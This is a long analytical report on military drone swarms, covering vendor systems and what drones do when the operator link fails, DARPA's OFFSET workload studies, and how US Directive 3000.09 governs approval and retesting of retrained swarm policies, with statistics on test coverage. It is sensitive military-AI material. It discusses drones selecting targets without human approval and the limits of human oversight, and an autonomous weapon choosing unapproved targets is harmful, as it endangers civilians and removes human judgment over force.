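RUSI judged in July 2026 that "single operator, multi-platform" best describes current technology, and that nobody has used swarms on a meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. The first judgement fits most of these cases. The operator in Florida had three drones and three targets, and the software mainly had to keep the drones apart and on time. The Swedish strike involved only one drone. Scout AI's vehicles do respond to one another's discoveries, but through a central planner.

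Swarmer is the best counter-example, because its three drones adjust to one another and so qualify as a swarm by that test. Robert Tollast, who wrote RUSI's assessment, had earlier told The Wall Street Journal that Swarmer's operations fell short of a full swarm, which could mean hundreds of drones moving together and reacting by themselves. Almost nothing meets that standard. Tollast added that even a little autonomous teaming would be impressive.

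The figures strongly support the second judgement. A hundred missions with three drones each amount to 300 flights, while Ukraine produced over 1.5 million drones in one year. Even if 50 units had used the software as often as the officer's unit did, their 15,000 flights would equal about 1% of that year's production.

The British Army's trial is the hardest to classify, because Dstl, the UK defence ministry's science laboratory, does not explain how the drones divide their work, what a soldier can decide during a flight or whether any part is learned. Dstl says that soldiers have experimented for eight weeks with a test bed of eight drones, and that more trials are planned for 2026 and 2027. The laboratory tried two designs, one from Saab-owned BlueBear and the other from a group of companies led by Applied Intuition. It calls the method "collective control", and a brigadier involved in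 the project speaks of robots "commanded as collaborative groups", which is close to the definition of a true swarm. The only task Dstl names is reconnaissance, and it does not mention weapons.

RUSI sees value in the simpler arrangement, in which a planning application lets one team, or even one person, direct tens of long-range drones. It cites evidence that Russian salvos of hundreds, launched without such software, are less efficient than smaller ones. In Operation Spiderweb in 2025, Ukraine struck Russian bombers with 117 partly autonomous drones, and its small drones have destroyed costly air defences after taking off from uncrewed boats. The software included autopilots and machine vision. These successes are not evidence for learned group tactics, and they suggest that armed forces can gain a good deal before they need such tactics.

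### When the operator's link is cut

Drones can divide up a search or coordinate their arrival times while a person chooses every target, so coordination alone does not make a group of drones an autonomous weapon. The important change is allowing the drones to choose targets too, and jamming pushes designers towards this because it can cut drones off from their operators.

A drone that loses its operator can go home, finish an attack that a person has already ordered, or look for a target of its own. RUSI considers the first easy to program even into a simple group, which could turn back or take another route on meeting electronic warfare. The makers have disclosed this much about the others:

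| System | When the operator's link fails | Can it choose a new target? |
|---|---|---|
| Nemyx | Each drone continues its assigned task, according to Chip.pl | Not disclosed; the operator chose the targets in Florida and Hawaii |
| Scaleout's software | The drone keeps searching, ranking and pursuing with its onboard computer | Yes, within criteria that people set |
| Swarmer | Not fully disclosed; the drones coordinate with one another at close range | Unclear; the company says that a human decides whether to fire |
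| Scout AI's Fury | Works with "degraded" communications, according to the company | Not disclosed; it can change the plan and redirect vehicles |
| British test bed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

In *Pentagon's Mass-Drone Test Signals Near-Term Deployment*, Auterion's chief executive promotes the independence of the Nemyx drones, saying the customer was willing to put live warheads on drones "not directly controlled by the operator". If a Nemyx drone is shot down and another takes over its target, a person has still chosen that target. The same priority software would produce an autonomous weapon if it could add targets that no person had approved, so the contents of the target list matter more than how sophisticated the coordination is.

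Scaleout's software is designed to let the drone switch targets without the operator if one with a higher score comes into view during the mission. The Swedish strike did not test this under jamming. Tom's Hardware reports that the mission did not need communications, but according to Amir the link stayed up throughout, so the standby pilot could presumably have intervened.

A drone that is meant only to finish an attack can also end up choosing the target. When Scaleout's drone loses sight of a vehicle, it flies to the last known position, keeps looking, and resumes the attack once it recognises the target with enough confidence. If a truck driving at 10 metres per second disappears behind trees for 20 seconds, it could be anywhere within 200 metres, an area of about 13 hectares. The recognition software might be unable to distinguish it from a second truck of the same type in that area.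 The drone would then attack a vehicle that nobody had chosen. A time limit on pursuit would reduce this risk. The software already records the time of the last sighting and the confidence level of the recognition, and Scaleout describes this record as a basis for deciding whether to continue.

Links can also be intermittent. According to *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low-contact, high-autonomy drones*, a Swarmer operator may transmit only once a minute. A drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 900 metres in that time, so an order to stop could arrive after the drone has dropped its bomb.

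The most serious claim about combat use is that ten Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers with no person taking part in the final decision. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), by the researcher Gerald Mako, discusses the report. The drones reportedly cut their communications near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, then searched for targets with onboard AI. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and surfaced in June 2026, but Ukraine has not confirmed it. One interested source speaking two years later is thin evidence, though the account is technically plausible, since the Swedish drone found and attacked a vehicle with a processor that hobbyists can buy. The report calls the ten drones a swarm, but Mako relays no evidence that they coordinated or had learned to coordinate.

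Mako also writes that Ukraine prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of interception. This seems to conflict with Auterion's claim that it has shipped more than 30,000 Skynode Strike kits there, if these kits guide drones to a target automatically. The rule may cover only the choice of target, or frontline units may not follow it.

### Whether drones should choose their own targets

The military case for finishing an attack without a link to an operator is strong. CSIS attributes a large rise in successful strikes to autonomous navigation, in forces that still left engagement decisions to people. Most of that benefit would therefore remain if a person had to choose every target. A coordinated group can also wear down defences. RUSI expects that dozens of drones attacking together would quickly exhaust the ammunition of Arena, a Russian system that shoots down weapons approaching a tank.

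Letting drones choose new targets adds a smaller and less certain gain. It would help on long flights, where a target may move or be destroyed before the drones arrive. If three of ten drones find their targets gone, a strict rule against choosing new ones wastes those three, and an enemy who knows the rule can jam the link and move his vehicles. Waiting for a person to approve each new target would also slow the attack, and Auterion's chief executive wants the time between decision and impact to be shorter than the enemy's reaction time.

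Mako's main objection is that the laws of war impose duties that need human judgment: an attacker must distinguish soldiers from civilians, weigh expected civilian harm against the military gain, and take precautions. A simple calculation supports him on the duty to distinguish. Suppose a recogniser correctly flags 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of civilian ones. In an area with 5 military and 500 civilian vehicles, it will flag about five of each, so roughly half of the drone's possible targets will be civilian. On a stretch of front with no civilian traffic, the same recogniser would make almost no such errors, so the limits people set on the search area can matter as much as the quality of the learned software.

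Weighing civilian harm is harder still. The factors Scaleout mentions in its ranking describe the target and how well the drone has seen it, but not the people who may be standing next to it. A commander can weigh that harm before launch if the drone will search a small area for a few minutes, but can only guess if it may search for an hour.

Commanders remain legally responsible for the weapons they use, Mako notes, but it becomes less clear how to divide the blame with the engineers, the manufacturer and the state. Evidence may also be lost, because a drone without a link sends back no video and one that explodes on impact destroys its own records. Scaleout's software stores detections and transmits them when a connection returns, which would help investigators if the drone survived. Without such a record, an armed force could more easily deny a mistake, and outsiders would find the denial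 harder to disprove.

Mako also fears that two automated forces could escalate a crisis faster than people can stop it, as trading programs have done in financial crashes. This is a reasonable concern about future swarms, but the present cases don't test it because each involves a few drones on one side. His worry about gradual change is more immediate. Scaleout designed its modules to let users run them at different levels of autonomy, depending on the mission and the rules of engagement. An aircraft used for scouting one day could select its own targets the next, after a change of settings that nobody could detect from outside.

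### American plans for larger groups

The United States is buying software to command many kinds of robots through one system. *An AI Brain to Control an Army of Robots* reports that the Pentagon has an $11 million contract with Scout AI for Ox, an "autonomous vehicle orchestrator". An orchestrator turns a commander's aim into tasks for drones, ground vehicles and boats, which may come from different makers. Jacobs reports that Scout AI held four Pentagon contracts and was competing for another to control swarms of drones.

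Weapons already in use are also getting coordination software. LUCAS, a low-cost attack drone that US forces used in the war with Iran, is to receive a swarming capability from Hivemind, according to TWZ's *U.S. Military's LUCAS Kamikaze Drone Is Getting Hivemind Swarming Capability*. Shield AI, which makes Hivemind, also built one of the learned agents for the X-62A, but this does not mean the swarming software is learned. Chip.pl reports that Auterion thinks the US Army could field Nemyx before the end of 2026.

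A common orchestrator would make it easier to add learned coordination, because the Pentagon could replace one piece of software instead of rebuilding every drone. But a fault in that software could affect every machine it controls. None of the armed tests described here involved more than a handful of drones striking real targets, so there is little published evidence to support the plans for larger groups or to show how many robots one person can supervise.

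## One commander and more than 100 robots: DARPA's OFFSET exercises

The armed tests involved too few drones to show whether one person can supervise a large swarm. The best evidence on that comes from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a DARPA programme that held six field exercises between March 2018 and November 2021. In the last one, a single operator could have more than 100 small drones and ground robots to direct around a mock town. The robots' weapons were imaginary and, as far as published accounts show, people had written their tactics. The exercises are therefore good evidence that one person can launch and direct a large programmed swarm, but much weaker evidence that the same person could control its use of force or supervise tactics it had learned.

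### The robots and the mock town

DARPA hired Northrop Grumman and a team led by Raytheon BBN to build complete swarm systems. It also paid smaller teams, which it called "sprinters", to add tactics, sensors and controls (DARPA, 2020). The Raytheon-led team had planned to bring at least 250 robots to the final exercise but arrived with 139 drones and 44 ground robots (*Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, 2023). The robots were commercial models that cost about $750 to $3,900 each.

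The exercise took place at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, in a training town about 300 metres across with some 45 buildings. The organisers put up printed markers, similar to QR codes, to represent civilians, hostile fighters, explosives and the "high-value targets" that the swarm had to find and secure. To attack, a robot exchanged Bluetooth signals with a transmitter beside the marker, and a hostile transmitter could disable a robot in the same way. A disabled ground robot had to drive to a marker representing a medic to be "revived" before it could resume its mission. A person revived the drones by walking through the launch area with a transmitter.

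The Raytheon-led team's commander worked indoors, out of sight of the swarm, and wore a virtual-reality headset. The headset showed a three-dimensional model of the town that the commander could turn, shrink or enlarge with hand controllers. Icons gave each robot's battery level and current task, and a ring around each hostile marker showed the range of its imaginary weapon. There was no live video, because the team had found in earlier exercises that poor pictures and limited radio capacity made it of little use outdoors.

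### Choosing a play

The commander mostly controlled the swarm through plays, known in OFFSET as "tactics", which are stored group behaviours that a person selects and adjusts. For the Surveil play, for example, the commander could point at a building, and the software would choose nearby drones with suitable cameras. Each drone then planned its own route. Other plays cordoned off an area, explored the inside of a building or brought robots home. Before a mission, the team also combined plays into a plan with several phases, and the commander started each phase by pressing a virtual button.

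A measure called fan-out helps explain why plays are necessary. It estimates how many robots one person can run individually:

$$\text{fan-out}=\frac{NT+IT}{IT}$$

$NT$ is how long a robot can work without attention, and $IT$ is how long a person takes to give the robot new instructions. If a robot can be left alone for 90 seconds and needs 10 seconds of attention, one person can run ten robots. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, an account of the Northrop Grumman system by Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), reports a similar figure of eight to twelve from earlier experiments. But if the same 10 seconds starts a play for 20 robots, one person can run 200.

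Northrop Grumman's operator called plays by drawing on a map with a mouse. At the start of one mission, the operator sent out every available robot using nine plays and 14 drawn shapes. The team used only 13 different plays in the whole exercise, and would have needed more if its robots had navigated better. Its ground robots could not steer accurately enough to enter buildings, so the team took part mainly in the reconnaissance phase and seldom in the raids that were supposed to follow.

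### Estimating workload from the body

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* They were members of the Raytheon-led team and measured the workload of its two commanders over 12 shifts at the final exercise. Because of rain, the team held four shifts in a hotel conference room with only simulated robots. The other eight took place in the mock town, usually with some simulated robots alongside the real ones.

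The commanders wore a chest strap that recorded their heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that picked up how fast and how loudly they spoke. A meter on the table measured background noise. Every five seconds, neural networks turned these readings into estimates of mental, physical, listening and speaking workload. The researchers combined the estimates into one score:

$$W=100\times\frac{m+f}{70.4}$$

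Here $m$ is the contribution of the components they measured, $f$ is an average value used for any they could not measure, and 70.4 is the maximum in an earlier model of such work. A score of 60 or more counted as overload, and a score of 25 or less counted as too little work.

Visual workload was the most important component that had to be estimated, because an eye tracker would not fit under the headset. Adams and colleagues expected it to be one of the main burdens of the job, yet they used the same average for it in every score, so the method cannot detect a peak in visual workload. If the measured components contribute 28.7 and the average for visual workload is 10, the score is 55, which is normal. But if the commander is searching a crowded display and the true visual figure is 18, the score should be 66, which is overload.

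Other errors may have pushed the scores up. Stress raises heart rate, and on one shift the physical estimate reached the overload range although the commander was not moving enough to explain it. The commanders also rated their own workload about every ten minutes, and their ratings were generally lower than the estimates. The noise meter failed at some point in every shift, and the neural networks came from research on people supervising a single simulated aircraft. The scores are more useful for showing when workload rose than for measuring its exact level.

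### Three per cent, unevenly spread

Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1%, although the paper prints 3.2%) were in the overload range, equivalent to about half an hour in 17 hours. No estimate was low enough to count as too little work. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* brought the result to a wider audience in 2024. It appears to describe the same study, and the publication that ZME Science cites has the same title.

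The average hides large differences between shifts, and they do not follow the number of robots:

| Shift in November 2021 | Robots available | Share of estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|
| 11th, 15:00 | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| 16th, 10:00, with visitors watching | 91 real, 30 simulated | 7.7% |
| 17th, 12:00, with network failures | Up to 125 simulated, later 81 real and 30 simulated | 6.1% |
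| 13th, 14:30 | 74 real, 20 simulated | 2.2% |
| 11th, 13:00 | 80 simulated | 0.9% |
| 18th, 13:30, with two commanders | 140 real, 50 simulated | 0% for the one measured |

The same person commanded both 11 November shifts shown here and experienced far more overload with 26 robots than with 80. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that workload doesn't simply increase with the number of robots.

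The number of robots available is also larger than the number moving at any moment. Drone batteries lasted 10 to 20 minutes, and hostile markers knocked out many robots soon after launch. On the 16th, the commander sent out 74 different real robots in the first 35 minutes, many of them more than once. The shift's total of 103 included simulated robots. Northrop Grumman's claim is stronger in this respect, because its operator had 174 real robots in use at the same time.

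### What caused the peaks

The commanders were busiest when the automation stopped working and they had to step in. On the 16th, the team launched as many robots as possible at once to impress the visitors, and many blocked one another's paths. A commander would normally wait for the robots to clear their own paths, but this time the commander intervened early to get the swarm moving, and 16% of the workload estimates in the first 35 minutes were in the overload range. Workload also rose when the commander had to work out which returning drones had finished their tasks and which the enemy had knocked out.

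The longest period of overload, 4 minutes and 15 seconds, came on the 17th, when there was almost no swarm to control. The mobile network that linked the robots kept failing, and the team, which had been trying to test two drones in high wind, was restarting the system with 30 simulated robots. Later in the shift the commander had more than 100 simulated robots at work, and the scores stayed mostly normal. However, the simulated robots could not block one another, so the commander avoided one of the main problems that real robots caused.

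Choosing robots one by one was another heavy burden. In shifts that mixed real and simulated drones, the software sometimes assigned both to the same play. One commander had to pick out only the simulated ones, knowing that a mistake could launch a real drone near the safety crew. Adams and colleagues quote a commander who said they had no attention left for higher-level tasks when they could not rely on automatic selection. Talking with teammates also added to the load, because commanders had to turn their attention away from the virtual town to understand a request.

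At one point, the robots' position reports were at least half a minute late, but the team kept issuing orders. "We were flying blind," one commander told the researchers. A drone flying at 5 metres per second covers 150 metres in half a minute, about half the width of the town. In these accounts, the problems came from an overstretched network and buildings that blocked the signal, not from enemy jamming.

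### The people behind the operator

One person gave the robots their orders, but Taranta and colleagues describe a larger team. A commander set the objectives and decided what to do next, and the operator turned those decisions into plays. A "health engineer" watched the network and diagnosed faulty robots. A field operations officer led eight or nine people who set out, repaired and recovered the robots and watched for accidents. An engineer from the radio supplier helped with the network. The team had 13 or 14 people for 174 robots, or about 13 robots per person.

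Many of the field jobs were needed because of short battery life and test safety rules, and Taranta and colleagues expect better hardware to reduce them. The commander and the health engineer will be harder to do without. The team divided the work this way after learning over several exercises how much responsibility one person could handle without being overloaded. On that evidence, planning the mission, directing the swarm and keeping it working were too much for one person.

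The Raytheon-led team also had people changing batteries, watching for accidents and running the software that passed orders to the robots. Another team member often told the commander which plays to use. Neither team tested having one person do all of these jobs.

Both teams also used experts. The two commanders in the workload study had helped develop the system, had worked on the project since 2017 and used the interface for several hours a week. Soldiers with ordinary training might find the work much harder.

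### Attacks that nobody had to judge

Adams and colleagues measured the commanders' workload but did not test whether they could tell a good target from a bad one or stop a particular attack in time. A low workload score does not show that they could, because a commander who isn't checking the robots' decisions also has less to do.

The exercise made targets easy to identify. A robot read the number on a marker and used a table to look up whether it had found a civilian or a fighter and how to respond. Real recognition software makes mistakes, and Adams and colleagues expect that false identifications, or weighing the software's confidence scores, could add to the commander's workload. Without live video, the commander would also be judging an icon that the software had already labelled.

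In the Northrop Grumman system, the operator could order an attack by drawing a gesture on the map, and the software chose the marker nearest to it. This method is quick, and a wrong selection is harmless when the targets are printed markers. With real targets, a slightly careless gesture could select an ambulance parked beside a military truck.

There could also be too many decisions for one person. In one run with 100 robots, the swarm detected 600 markers in about 20 minutes, or one every two seconds. If only one in 20 had needed a human decision about an attack, the operator would have faced one every 40 seconds while also directing the rest of the swarm. Plays let an operator send 20 drones to search a street with one order, but an operator who approved 20 attacks that way would not have considered each target separately. To keep a person "in the loop" for each attack, an armed swarm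 of this size would need several people to approve attacks, or would have to attack much less often.

### Learned tactics did not visibly reach the field

OFFSET did try to produce learned tactics. DARPA (2019) invited teams to use AI in the programme's simulators to "discover, learn, and harden" new tactics. Charles River Analytics' *Human-Robot Collaboration* describes MERLIN, a project that used meta-reinforcement learning, in which a policy is trained on many variations of a task so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. The company argued that programmers could not revise tactics fast enough to keep up with changes in the enemy's strategy and the surroundings.

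DARPA's next round of contracts included Charles River among four teams working on swarm tactics, with field tests planned for December 2020 (DARPA, 2020). The fifth exercise was then cancelled because of COVID-19. DARPA names three sprinters at the final exercise, which brought a carrier that launches and recharges drones, agile fixed-wing aircraft, and simulated payloads for deceptive noise and for sensing through walls. Charles River had taken part in an earlier exercise, but its role there was to demonstrate ways for people to interact with the swarm, such as gestures and touch.

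None of these accounts mentions a machine-learned tactic running on the real robots. One could have been among the many plays that outside teams contributed, but DARPA and the two main teams had good reason to publicise it. The learned tactics most likely stayed in simulation. The workload results therefore come from commanders who could know, at least roughly, what each play was written to do.

### Verbruggen's four obstacles to control

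Two years before the final exercise, *The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, 2019) drew on research in swarm robotics to explain why people might struggle to control military swarms. The main obstacles it identifies are mental load, the design of the controls, broken communications and unpredictable group behaviour. OFFSET offers a good deal of evidence on the first three but little on unpredictable group behaviour, the obstacle that learning affects most.

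**Mental load.** Verbruggen argues that a swarm becomes harder to follow as it grows, because the possible interactions multiply. The exercises suggest that plays can overcome much of this difficulty as long as the automation works. She also warns that operators lose attention when they have too little to do. The commanders never had this problem, but their missions were busy and lasted at most three and a half hours. Someone watching a swarm guard a base every night might well lose attention.

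A tactic learned in crowded simulations might clear a blocked launch area without the commander's help. But the commanders' workload rose sharply when they stopped trusting the automatic selection of robots, and a learned tactic that occasionally behaved strangely could have the same effect. Commanders would have to either check it constantly or accept that they might miss its mistakes.

Verbruggen writes that playbooks reflect the intentions of their designers rather than their operators. She compares two American air-defence systems. Commanders of the Aegis system write rules for each new mission, while Patriot operators choose from ready-made modes. OFFSET combined both approaches, since the team wrote a plan for each mission and the commander added plays from a menu. The plan was hard to change once the mission had begun, and one commander complained that there was no real way to amend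 it when new threats appeared. The exercises could reveal little about conflicts between designers and operators, however, because the commanders were also developers.

If a play were learned, its menu label would describe only what the designer rewarded, and retraining could change the robots' behaviour without changing the label.

**Broken communications.** The exercises strongly support Verbruggen, who expects swarms to suffer from delays and limited radio capacity, because both teams had these problems. Northrop Grumman replaced its fixed Wi-Fi stations with radios that relay messages from robot to robot, so it no longer had to install equipment in the town beforehand. Its plays still depended on one central program, and the operator could not command a robot if that program failed or lost contact with it.

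Losing the link to a drone can be harder to manage when its behaviour is learned, although learning does not make the link more likely to fail. A commander who has lost contact with drones on a programmed search can estimate where they are from the route and the time elapsed. With a learned search, each drone's route may depend on what it has seen since the link failed, which the commander does not know.

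Verbruggen explains that engineers can verify that each robot follows its rules without being able to verify what the group will do. The blocked drones at Fort Campbell were a mild example, because each behaved sensibly but together they caused a jam. Some researchers even doubt that an operator could reliably abort a mission if an unpredictable swarm became dangerous. Repeatedly telling a half-scattered swarm to regroup can scatter it further, so the operator sometimes has to wait, which is difficult under pressure.

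Hälterlein (2025) argues in *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* that this unpredictability comes with the adaptability that makes swarms attractive, and that armed forces are responding with looser and less direct forms of command. Looser command is reasonable if a commander can rely on the limits within which the swarm adapts. OFFSET's swarms had far less freedom to adapt. People chose the plays, software assigned robots to them, and conventional planners worked out the routes. With learned coordination, a commander would have to find out from experience what normal behaviour looked like.

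Research on supervision has continued with *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), which deals with how varying the size of a swarm affects its operator's workload. For learned tactics, a more useful experiment would have the same operators supervise a programmed play and a learned play with the same name, each with a few hidden faults. The researchers would count the faults the operators noticed in time to stop the swarm. No such experiment appears to have been published.

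## Approving a retrained swarm under US weapons rules

The commanders at Fort Campbell could know roughly what each play would do because people had written it. When a swarm's tactics are learned, a commander has to rely on the officials who tested and approved them. Those officials approved one version of the swarm's learned policy, and each retraining produces a new version. US weapons rules require new tests after a change, but officials judge how much testing is enough and when a retrained weapon needs a new approval.

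Suppose the US Army wants to field a swarm of 50 small attack drones. A learned recogniser finds armoured vehicles, and a learned policy decides how the drones spread out, approach the targets and divide them among themselves. Before launch, a commander sets an area of 4 square kilometres and a time limit of 20 minutes. The swarm may attack any armoured vehicle it finds within those limits. Six months after approval, the enemy changes its camouflage and engineers retrain the swarm.

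### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main rules are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It permits autonomous weapons if their design allows commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 government paper cited by the Congressional Research Service calls "appropriate" a flexible term, with no fixed level for every weapon. The Directive does not require a human operator in the loop, and much of it covers how to approve weapons that attack without further human action. However, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that a Pentagon official said in June 2026 that under the Directive an operator had always been "in the loop".

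The strictest procedure is a review by senior officials. Whether a weapon needs one depends on who selects the targets, regardless of how much of its software is learned. If an operator marked each vehicle for the 50 drones, the weapon would be semi-autonomous and exempt. In the example, the drones select the targets, so the Army needs the review. The Army could not avoid the review by claiming that the commander had selected "armoured vehicles" as a group, because under the Directive a general class of targets does not count as a "specific target group".

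Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a harder case, in which a brigade launches a swarm at a particular tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the swarm then hunts for individual tanks in the area, it is unclear whether a person still selected them. A recogniser might identify each tank's model but not whether the tank belonged to the original formation.

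Some defensive weapons are also exempt from the senior review, including those that protect bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attack. An operator must supervise them, and they may target only objects, not people. The same learned policy could therefore be exempt if the Army used it to intercept drones attacking a base.

The attack swarm needs approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff examine the design. They must verify that the swarm can complete its attacks within the commander's limits on time and area, and that it will otherwise stop or ask for instructions. They also check how the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research, and the three officials examine test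 results, training, a plan for monitoring the weapon in use, and a legal review.

The tests must be realistic, with an enemy who adapts, and must include an analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", which matters especially for swarms. Testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the software using new data. The Department of Defense thus treats fast retraining partly as a safety measure, because it lets engineers correct faults soon after finding them.

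Engineers could train and fly several versions before any senior official has to approve one, because formal development begins only after an early design review, and fielding means operational use, which excludes tests, exercises and experiments. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need, although the Pentagon now has to notify Congress of any waiver.

Outsiders cannot tell how strictly officials apply the review. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 finding that no weapon was known to have gone through the review, and says an official in 2023 would not comment on individual weapons. Congress has since required a yearly report to its defence committees on approvals and deployments.

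### An unfinished rewrite and fewer testers

President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the Directive and ordered yearly reviews, as DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports. The deadline passed in early September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version. As of December 2026, the 2023 text therefore remains the best public guide to the rules.

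Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* reports that the memorandum requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The update is also meant to ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). However, an analysis in Small Wars Journal (2026) suggests that the new version may relax the requirements for human judgment over lower-risk systems.

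Senator Ruben Gallego warned Hegseth that a hurried rewrite of the rules could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Michael Horowitz, the former official who worked on the 2023 version, told NOTUS he was less worried because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. This is a good argument about faults that endanger American troops or waste their weapons, but it is weaker for faults that harm only civilians, because the unit using the weapon may never notice them.

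The Directive gives the Pentagon's operational test office much of the responsibility for retrained weapons. The office sets standards for testing changes and approves the test plans of major programmes. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it cut to 46 people, about half its previous staff, arguing that some of its work was redundant. The armed services still run tests, but the cut left fewer people outside the services to check the results.

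AI oversight is short of staff too. The office responsible for it had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). The Government Accountability Office also questioned officials from ten military AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their project after deployment (KJZZ, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage, but the Directive depends on monitoring to reveal when a weapon needs new tests.

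There is little newer guidance on testing. Small Wars Journal notes that Trump's memorandum calls for standard methods of testing high-security AI, but it is unclear whether anyone has completed them. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) makes 13 recommendations and finds that the Pentagon could buy weapons faster if it copied the iterative testing of leading companies. Testing in small rounds throughout development would suit a learned control policy that engineers retrain often.

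Congress may add its own rules. The Senate's draft defence bill for 2027 would put some of the Directive's testing requirements into law and make the Pentagon report incidents with autonomous weapons. It would also authorise a robotics command that could conduct its own operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Testing within the command could speed up retesting, but the command that wanted the swarm would also decide whether it had passed.

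### What retraining reopens

Once a weapon has completed its initial operational tests, the Directive calls for appropriate tests after "any further changes to the system" to show that critical safety features still work. The Congressional Research Service gives machine learning as an example of such a change. The Directive does not mention machine learning here, but its wording is broad enough to cover new network settings.

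It is harder to settle how much testing is "appropriate", because the detailed rules suit hand-written software. Testers have to look for new "operating states" and for changes in how the system moves between them. A drone might have states for searching, tracking and attacking. Retraining can make it attack from further away, or with less certainty about the target, without changing these states or the permitted moves between them. A tester who looked only for new states would miss the change.

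The senior officials need to review the swarm again only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what they approved, so that it falls outside the earlier approval. On a plain reading, the answer depends on what the engineers changed:

| Retraining | New tests? | New senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Images of the same vehicles in new camouflage | Yes | Probably not, if the first approval allowed for new camouflage |
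| A smaller penalty for collisions between drones | Yes | Unclear |
| Supply trucks added to the targets | Yes | Very likely |
| Training for cities instead of open country | Yes | Very likely |

Even the first case is open to argument, because new camouflage is an enemy countermeasure. Much depends on how broadly the officials wrote the original approval. If it covered armoured vehicles "in any camouflage", the swarm would not need their approval again when the camouflage changed.

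Hegseth set a more explicit rule for counter-drone weapons in a memo he signed in September 2026. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth reissued the memo in November. The rule prevents needless repeat reviews when two services buy the same interceptor. For a retrained policy, the rule is circular, because testers usually have to test the new version to find out whether it creates new risk.

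### What a clean test record establishes

If a drone fails on a proportion $p$ of flights, and the flights are independent, the chance of $n$ flights without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To find an upper limit on $p$ with 95% confidence, a tester looks for the failure rate that would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

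With 300 clean flights, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 flights are too few to show that. If one of the 300 flights fails, the limit rises to about 1.6%, and the tester needs roughly 474 flights in total, with no further failure, to bring it back to 1%. If the engineers retrain the swarm after the failure, the count starts again because the earlier flights tested a different policy.

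A limit of 1% per drone is not very reassuring for a swarm. If 50 drones each have a 1% chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is

$$1-0.99^{50}\approx 39\%$$

To get this below 1%, each drone's failure rate would have to be about 0.02%, and showing that would take around 15,000 single-drone flights without a failure. Testers could instead launch the full swarm 300 times. That is also 15,000 drone flights, but the result holds even if drones in the same launch tend to fail together, and the launches would also expose collisions and other problems that don't occur when drones fly alone. At four launches a day, the tests would take 75 days.

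The limit applies only to situations that arose in the tests. If a civilian vehicle appears in one flight out of 30, then 300 flights include about ten such encounters. Even if the drone decides correctly in all ten, it could still attack the vehicle in up to 26% of encounters. Testers therefore have to stage the dangerous cases.

Frequent retraining also creates more chances for a policy to pass testing by luck. A policy with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 flights without a failure. If engineers submit 20 such policies, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. An official who sees only the record of the successful test will think the policy is safer than it is.

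### Copies that fail together

Copies of one policy are likely to make the same mistake when they receive the same information. Low sun can blind every camera that faces it, and one convincing decoy can attract every drone that comes near. Drones that share detections can also spread an error to others that never had the decoy in view. Suppose again that each of the 50 drones fails on about 1% of flights. The consequences depend heavily on the cause:

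| Cause of the failures | Chance that any drone fails in a launch | Chance that ten or more fail | Average number that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate faults, such as a loose propeller | 39% | Less than one in a billion | 0.5 |
| A shared condition that makes every drone fail | 1% | 1% | 0.5 |
| A mixture, with a fifth of failures from a shared condition | 33% | 0.2% | 0.5 |

The average is the same in every row, so testers cannot tell from a failure rate measured on single drones whether a swarm will occasionally lose a member or occasionally fail completely. Even in the mixed case, the chance of at least one complete failure in 100 launches is 18%.

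Shared conditions also reduce the value of test flights. If testers make 300 flights in five days of similar weather, they have tried the policy in only five samples of weather. If a dangerous condition lasts all day, as haze can, five days without a failure show only that the condition occurs on fewer than about 45% of days. Testers learn more by spreading the flights over different seasons, places and opponents, but this takes longer than flying them all in one week.

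In war, an enemy can deliberately create the conditions that make a swarm fail. If they discover that a certain decoy attracts every drone, they will put it out before each attack, and a failure that testers saw once in 500 launches will become routine.

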